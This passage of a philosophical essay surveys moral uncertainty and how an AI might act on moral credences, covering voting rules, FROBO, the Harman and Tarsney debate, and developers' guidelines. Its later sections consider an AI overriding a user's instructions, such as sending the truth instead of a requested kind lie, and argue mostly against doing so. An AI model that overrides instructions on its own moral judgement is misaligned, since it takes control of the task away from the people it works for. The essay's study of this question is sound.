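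The agent moved around a small grid while a trolley rolled towards a group of people. It could stand on a switch to divert the trolley, and in some versions it could push a large man onto the track or trigger a "doomsday" that harmed many people. In one version, the choice was:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley towards two people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
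| Duty-based theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways to combine the theories. One of them, "Nash voting", doesn't require the designer to put the theories on a common scale. A separate part of the program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The agent multiplies each part's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The parts learn to vote by competing, ideally until none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy.

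But each part learned to put all its votes on its preferred action. In a single trolley problem, the agent therefore followed the theory with the higher credence, whether the trolley threatened two people or many more. In the three-way choice, the agent almost never chose the obvious compromise of diverting the trolley towards the two people. Nash voting became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because the parts had a reason to save votes for later.

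The other method was variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to sequences of decisions by averaging the variance over the situations the agent encountered. This gave the theories equal influence overall but still allowed the stakes to be higher in some situations than in others. This agent did choose the compromise when its credences were fairly similar, and it became more willing to divert the trolley as the number of people in danger rose.

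The weakness of equalising the variances appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday option, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory. Neither theory favours doomsday, and the agent never chose it, but in many cases adding it made the agent stop diverting the trolley. Suppose the trolley will hit ten people unless the agent diverts it towards one. If we equalise the variances with only these two options, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With doomsday included, that credence has to be above about 0.77, because doomsday widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes small by comparison.

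Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule without randomness has at least one of three defects: one voter always gets its way, the rule sometimes picks an option when every voter prefers another, or adding an option sometimes makes a previously rejected one win. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the best method may depend on the task.

### Credences that change with the context

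In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that a machine should adjust its moral credences to its circumstances. In their example, a machine called FROBO is sent to a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory, which represent the shares of people who favour each theory.

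FROBO calculates that saving the insulin will save the most lives, but it has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it considers the left room, and rescale the credences to add up to 1. For that room, the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13. For the right room, where FROBO can easily predict the result, it stays at 0.6. (They also suggest a more cautious adjustment, which takes the smallest of the numbers instead of multiplying them.)

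Under utilitarianism, the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0. Under the duty-based theory, the left room is worth 0 and the right room 3. With the adjusted numbers, the left room scores about 0.13 and the right room scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO rescues the patient. FROBO would make the same choice without the adjustment, because the left room would still score only 0.6.

In another example, the adjustment does change the choice, with a strange result. FROBO is now unsure between two forms of utilitarianism, one of which includes a rule about saving lives that is easy to apply to the patient:

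| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value on utilitarianism without the rule | 1 | 0 |
| Value on utilitarianism with the rule | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences, without and with the rule | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The left room is better on both theories, but FROBO goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women at one university once had a higher admission rate than men in every department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that FROBO's choice is not necessarily a mistake.

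The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. If FROBO used the same credences for both rooms, an option that was better on every theory would always have the higher total. The reversal is possible only because FROBO's credence in a theory depends on which room it is considering, even though the room has no bearing on whether the theory is true. In the first hospital example, its credence in utilitarianism is 0.13 for one room and 0.6 for the other. If these were credences that utilitarianism is true, FROBO would be willing to buy a £1 bet on utilitarianism for £0.60 and sell the same bet for £0.13, losing £0.47 whether or not utilitarianism is true.

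A Bayesian would keep the credence in utilitarianism unchanged and account for doubt about the blockade when calculating the value of each action. Suppose that on utilitarianism, going left is worth 1 if the blockade lasts and −1 if it ends, and FROBO thinks these are equally likely. Going left then has an expected value of 0. But a small robot may not be able to estimate such probabilities, and giving less weight to calculations it does badly could be a reasonable shortcut.

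We could also interpret the adjusted numbers as FROBO's confidence that it has applied each theory correctly to each room. That confidence can differ between rooms without being incoherent. But then the numbers shouldn't have to add up to 1, because FROBO might have applied both theories correctly or neither.

So the adjusted numbers are better understood as weights for how useful a theory is to a particular robot in a particular place. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in either of the ways they describe. These weights have one advantage over moral credences, because developers can test them by counting how often FROBO's predictions come true. A survey can likewise test whether 60% of people favour utilitarianism, but FROBO could pass both tests whether or not utilitarianism is true.

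## Should an AI act on its moral credences?

All of these rules assume that an agent's moral credences should affect what it does. Some philosophers deny this. They agree that people should take account of uncertainty about facts, such as whether a bottle contains arsenic, but they think uncertainty about morality doesn't affect what anyone ought to do. If they are right, an AI would be mistaken to leave steak off the menu because of a 0.1 credence that eating meat is wrong, even if it did the arithmetic correctly.

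### Does a false moral view excuse anyone?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has heard a speaker say that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and he is 90% sure that the speaker is mistaken. Suppose that breaking the promise is 10 units bad if the speaker is mistaken, and that keeping it is 1,000 units bad if the speaker is right. The expected badness is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 for refusing to teach Sue and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for teaching her. If Bob should maximise expected choiceworthiness, he should refuse.

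Harman thinks this is clearly the wrong answer. Bob knows he would be treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female, and Sue could reasonably resent it even if he explained that he was only being careful. On Harman's view, which she calls actualism, what people ought to do usually depends on what they believe about the facts and on which moral theory is true, not on their moral credences. She accepts that a slaveholder who is only 10% confident that beating slaves is deeply wrong should stop, but she thinks he should stop because he knows he is beating captive people, not because of his 10% credence.

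Harman's main argument is about blame. Suppose a woman gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. She isn't to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked the same way, anyone who was certain of a false moral view would be blameless for following it. Her counterexample is Max, who works for the Mafia and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. Harman thinks he is obviously to blame.

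Harman argues that Max is to blame for the killings themselves, not only for any carelessness in forming his views. Ethics is hard, and Max may have thought about it as much as most people do, listened to the objections, and decided that everyone else is too soft. She thinks he is still to blame because he doesn't care enough about the people he kills. Many non-philosophers seem to share her view of such cases. In a dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty, Theisen found that lay people did not see moral ignorance as an excuse.

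Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, replies that blame and rationality are separate, so Max might be acting rationally, given his beliefs, and still deserve blame. Tarsney also suspects that false moral views sometimes do excuse people. He uses Samuel Kerstein's example of a colonel who knows where several persecuted families are hiding and expects that she would reveal it under torture. She reasons carefully from Kant's ethics, concludes that she may kill herself to protect them, and does so. Suppose she made a subtle error, and the true moral law forbids suicide even then. Her sincere belief surely makes her less blameworthy. Tarsney suspects that we judge Max differently partly because his view is so repugnant that we can't really imagine him having good reasons for it.

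This answers the argument from blame, but it doesn't explain what Bob should do. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) proposes using epistemic probabilities instead of a person's actual credences. If the speeches contain no good reason to think that women shouldn't drive, then impressing Bob doesn't make that claim 10% probable. This seems right about Bob, but it depends on a standard for reasonable moral probabilities, which Sepielli has yet to work out.

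### Caring about people or about being right

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha wants steak for dinner. She has studied the arguments about meat and is almost sure that eating it is permissible, and in the example she is right. Weatherson thinks Carla would be wrong to use the bottle, but that Martha may eat the steak.

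Carla and Martha would play safe for different reasons. Carla would leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she doesn't have to if eating meat is permissible. Her only reason to order tofu would be to avoid doing wrong, whatever "wrong" turns out to mean. Following Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this motive a fetish. A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child does it for the child's sake, not because it is the right thing to do.

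Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* makes a similar but more cautious argument. Hedden gives three reasons why philosophers want a sense of "ought" that depends on what people believe about the facts: the facts may be out of reach, people need guidance, and ignorance often excuses. He doubts these reasons apply to moral uncertainty. If people can know basic moral truths by thought alone, those truths are in principle within reach. He thinks wanting guidance on how to hedge between moral theories is fetishistic, although wanting to think more about a moral question is not. Ignorance could also excuse someone without changing what they ought to do. For example, a brutal upbringing may partly excuse a violent man, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

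Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, gives three replies. First, someone who is unsure whether animals matter can still be moved by an animal's suffering, though less strongly than if she were sure. Second, even if she acts out of concern for rightness, she may do so only when she is uncertain, and still save drowning children for their own sake. Third, a bad motive doesn't show that a rule is false, since we wouldn't tell someone to avoid an otherwise advisable act just because she would do it for the wrong reason.

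The reply about animals is the most convincing. A parent who is unsure whether a noise upstairs is a crying child checks for the child's sake, not out of concern for parental duty. Martha is unsure about what matters rather than what is happening, but it is hard to see why that should stop her from caring about the cow to some degree. Weatherson also accepts that caution makes sense when the doubt is factual. If Martha thinks it is wrong to kill anything with a soul, and suspects that cows have souls, she should not eat the steak. So his view would still let an AI avoid serving fish because fish might feel pain.

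### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

An agent who is unsure what is right may also be unsure which rule to use for deciding. Weatherson imagines someone who divides her credence between three theories, X, Y and Z. In this table, a negative value means that the option is wrong according to that theory:

| Option | X (credence 0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability that it is permissible | Expected value |
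|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The right option is A, but she thinks it is horrible. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she chooses B. If she maximises expected value, she chooses D. If she can't decide between these rules, she might avoid whatever either rule ranks last and choose C. But she could doubt that rule too, and would then need another rule to settle the doubt.

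Weatherson concludes that every theory must eventually judge people by a standard they may not accept. He would rather judge them by what is really valuable than by a technical rule for managing uncertainty.

Tarsney agrees that some principle must apply whatever the agent believes, but he thinks it should be a principle of rationality, not a moral theory. He proposes the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form is that rationality requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. He argues that following this principle is part of being rational, so even someone who doubts it must follow it. He treats any further rules as rough methods for working out what the principle requires. A person with limited time can stop looking for better methods when the likely benefit of more thought isn't worth the effort.

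This stops the regress, but perhaps too early. The simplest version of the principle applies when someone believes she ought to do a particular thing, so it doesn't help the woman choosing between B, C and D, who has no such belief. Stronger versions would require her to maximise expected value, but are harder to present as part of what it means to be rational. Tarsney discusses several versions without settling on one.

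### The case for acting on one's own judgement

The enkratic principle is also the basis of Tarsney's main argument for taking moral credences into account. If someone has good reason to believe that she ought to do something, and the belief doesn't motivate her at all, her mind is in conflict with itself. To extend this from beliefs to credences, he imagines that you are choosing how to organise a society. You are sure that only consequences matter, but not whether what matters is people's pleasure or the development of their abilities:

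| Way of life | Pleasure per person | Development per person |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks, study and exercise | 0 | 100 |
| Machines that simulate pleasant experiences | 100 | 0 |
| A free society with good schools and safe drugs | 95 | 95 |

You know that the free society isn't the best choice on either theory. But if you are evenly divided between the theories, its expected value is 95, compared with 50 for each of the others, and almost anyone would choose it. Someone who thinks moral credences are irrelevant can only tell you to choose the option that is actually best, and you don't know which one that is. Tarsney argues that such a person must either follow the theory they find most probable, which means using their credences after all, or have no reasoned way to choose.

 

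Harman and Weatherson can say which choice would be right, but they give no advice that an uncertain person could follow.

Tarsney's argument leaves the problem of confident error, because a person can have good reasons for a credence that is badly wrong. Staffel's *Normative Uncertainty and Probabilistic Moral Knowledge* (2019) explores whether people should act on what they know instead of on rational credences. She uses Sarah Moss's idea that a probabilistic belief can count as knowledge. For example, someone who reads a good forecast may know that rain is 70% likely, while someone who guesses the same number does not. On this approach, Max can't rely on his certainty about loyalty, because he doesn't know that loyalty permits murder.

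Staffel acknowledges problems with the proposal. Many philosophers think that a brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences as a normal person, all of them illusions, would be equally justified in its beliefs. Staffel's approach works well only if they are wrong. It also needs an account of how anyone can be rationally unsure of moral truths, which is especially hard to give if people can know those truths by thought alone.

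Suppose two AIs have the same moral credences and reason in the same way, but only one of them learned from people who were responding to moral truth. That AI's credences might amount to knowledge while the other's do not, and neither AI could tell the difference by examining its own reasoning. Developers can investigate where a model's credences came from, which is harder to do with a person. But they can't determine whether those credences amount to knowledge without knowing which of the people the model learned from were right.

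### Which arguments apply to an AI?

Harman's main argument depends on blame, and people probably can't sensibly blame today's AIs. If an AI gives cruel advice because of a false moral view, people will mostly blame its developer. But her example of Bob doesn't depend on blame. If an AI's training had left it with a credence of 0.1 that women shouldn't drive, it should still help Sue find driving lessons. The lesson for developers is that an AI shouldn't give weight to a moral credence merely because it holds that credence.

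The charge of fetishism concerns a person's character, and an AI may not have motives in the relevant sense, but a practical version of the worry still applies to AI. An AI whose only aim was to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be, might harm people if someone gave it a clever enough argument that doing so was right. If it also cared directly about the people it dealt with, it would have a reason to resist the argument.

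The regress doesn't depend on blame, so it applies to an AI as much as to a person. In practice it ends because developers build in a decision rule or training produces one. Either way, someone other than the AI has effectively chosen the standard, and that person could be wrong.

Tarsney's argument applies to any AI that has beliefs about what it ought to do. But the argument is about what is rational for the AI given those beliefs, not whether people should let the AI act on them. We can think a fanatic is perfectly coherent and still keep him away from weapons. Whether an AI should act on its moral credences therefore depends on what they would lead it to do, how accurate they are likely to be, and what happens if they are wrong.

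### Telling people how open a question is

The least risky use of a moral credence is to tell a user how open a moral question is. If someone asks whether eating meat is wrong, an AI can say it is about 60% confident that eating meat is wrong, and explain why. It makes little difference if the right number was 70%, because the user can think about the reasons and disagree. The AI mainly needs to avoid large errors, such as treating the wrongness of slavery as an open question or the ethics of euthanasia as a settled one.

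Mistakes are harder to notice when everyone consults the same model. Suppose a million people ask the same question, each of a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 70% chance of being right. About 300,000 people will get bad advice, but many of them will meet someone who was told something different. If they all ask one model with the same 70% chance, there is a 30% chance that they all get the same bad advice. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but nobody hears different advice. An AI should therefore always give its reasons, so that people can examine them.

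### Playing safe among permitted options

Suppose a user asks an AI to plan a dinner for twenty colleagues and doesn't mention meat. The AI can include meat or leave it out without disobeying anyone. Its credence that animals matter only needs to be roughly calibrated, unless that credence is close to the threshold for leaving meat out.

However, a choice that is cautious when one person makes it for themselves may not be cautious when it is made for millions. Weatherson, who credits the point to Dan Moller, notes that someone who gives up meat takes no moral risk, but a legislator who bans it does, because the ban may wrongly restrict people's freedom. An AI that quietly left meat off millions of menus would be somewhere in between. An AI can avoid most of this problem by telling users what it has done and offering to change it.

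Scale also affects how much thought a default deserves. If the wrong default does each group harm equivalent to losing £1, nobody planning a single dinner would spend a month studying ethics to avoid it. For a developer whose model plans a million dinners, the same mistake does harm equivalent to losing £1 million. Sepielli thinks the value of moral inquiry is the strongest evidence that moral uncertainty matters, since sometimes the right response to uncertainty is to think more. Hedden can instead explain the value of inquiry by saying that the true moral theory will usually favour more thought, because thinking makes people more likely to follow that theory. On both views, developers have much more reason than an individual to investigate.

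### Asking a person

An AI can also use its credences to decide when to check with someone. Suppose a user tells it to write to the owner of the dead pet and say that nothing could have saved the animal. Let p be the AI's credence that sending the message is wrong, L how bad that would be, q the chance that the user would stop a wrong message if asked, and c the cost of interrupting. The AI should ask if

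p × q × L > c.

If L is 20, q is 0.5 and c is 1, it should ask when p is above 0.1.

The main danger is too much confidence. An AI whose credence is 0.02 when it should be 0.2 sends the message without asking, and nobody finds out that there was anything to discuss. Too little confidence only wastes time in any one case, but across millions of users the unnecessary questions add up, and people who get them constantly start approving everything without reading it. If this lowers q to 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5, and the check loses most of its value. Developers could look for overconfidence by having the AI occasionally ask about messages it is confident about. The answers would show which kinds of cases people think the AI has overlooked, though they wouldn't prove what was right.

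### Overriding an instruction

An AI overrides an instruction if, for example, the user tells it to send someone a kind lie and it sends the truth instead. Declining to write the message is much less drastic, because the user can still write it.

Overriding instructions requires the most accurate credences. Suppose a model receives ten million instructions, and in 10,000 cases it has a credence of 0.99 that obeying would be seriously wrong. If those credences are calibrated and it overrides all 10,000 instructions, it will be mistaken about 100 times. If only 70% of the claims it holds at 0.99 are true, it will be mistaken about 3,000 times. Without a list of correct moral answers, nobody can tell from the model's record which error rate is closer to the truth. If all 10,000 judgements rest on one false principle, every override is a mistake. And since models' moral verdicts can change with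 the wording of a question, a dishonest user might be able to persuade a model to override an instruction it should follow.

A rule against overriding instructions will sometimes stop the AI from doing the right thing. But obeying the rule need not conflict with the AI's own judgement, as Tarsney's argument might suggest. Suppose that wrongly overriding is nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, so the AI should override only if its credence that overriding is right is above 0.9. Its argument supports a credence of 0.95, but it thinks there is an even chance that its reasoning in such cases is worthless and that the right credence is 0.5. Its overall credence is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, so by its own judgement it should not override. The AI can still refuse to help with something almost everyone condemns, because refusing in such cases doesn't require fine judgements about probabilities.

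### What developers ask for

Developers' documents leave AIs little room to override people on moral grounds. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes for calibrated uncertainty about ethics and lets Claude explore unusual moral conclusions, but wants it to keep a strong default of behaving conventionally. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should suspect the reasoning. It may openly object to a task or decline it.

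In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec now puts faithfulness to human intent first, followed by values such as minimising harm and being honest. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above an AI's autonomy and above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

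An AI can be unsure which moral theory is true and still be sure about many particular acts. If it divides all its credence among three theories that each imply torture for fun is wrong, its credence that such torture is wrong is 1. This partly answers the objection that calibrated moral uncertainty gives an AI too little guidance, though the AI still needs a decision rule to choose an action based on its credences.

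Another objection is that uncertainty leads to relativism, with the AI treating every moral view as equally good. But an AI with a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is wrong thinks that people who say it is permissible are probably mistaken. The objection would hold if the AI reported 0.8 to vegans and 0.2 to farmers, and developers can test for that by asking the same question on behalf of different users.

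An AI can still help people live by their own moral commitments, as long as this doesn't seriously harm others. If a Jain asks for a dinner menu, the AI can leave out meat and root vegetables, and if a Catholic asks for one on a Friday in Lent, it can suggest fish. If both then ask how likely it is that eating fish is wrong, the AI should give them the same answer.
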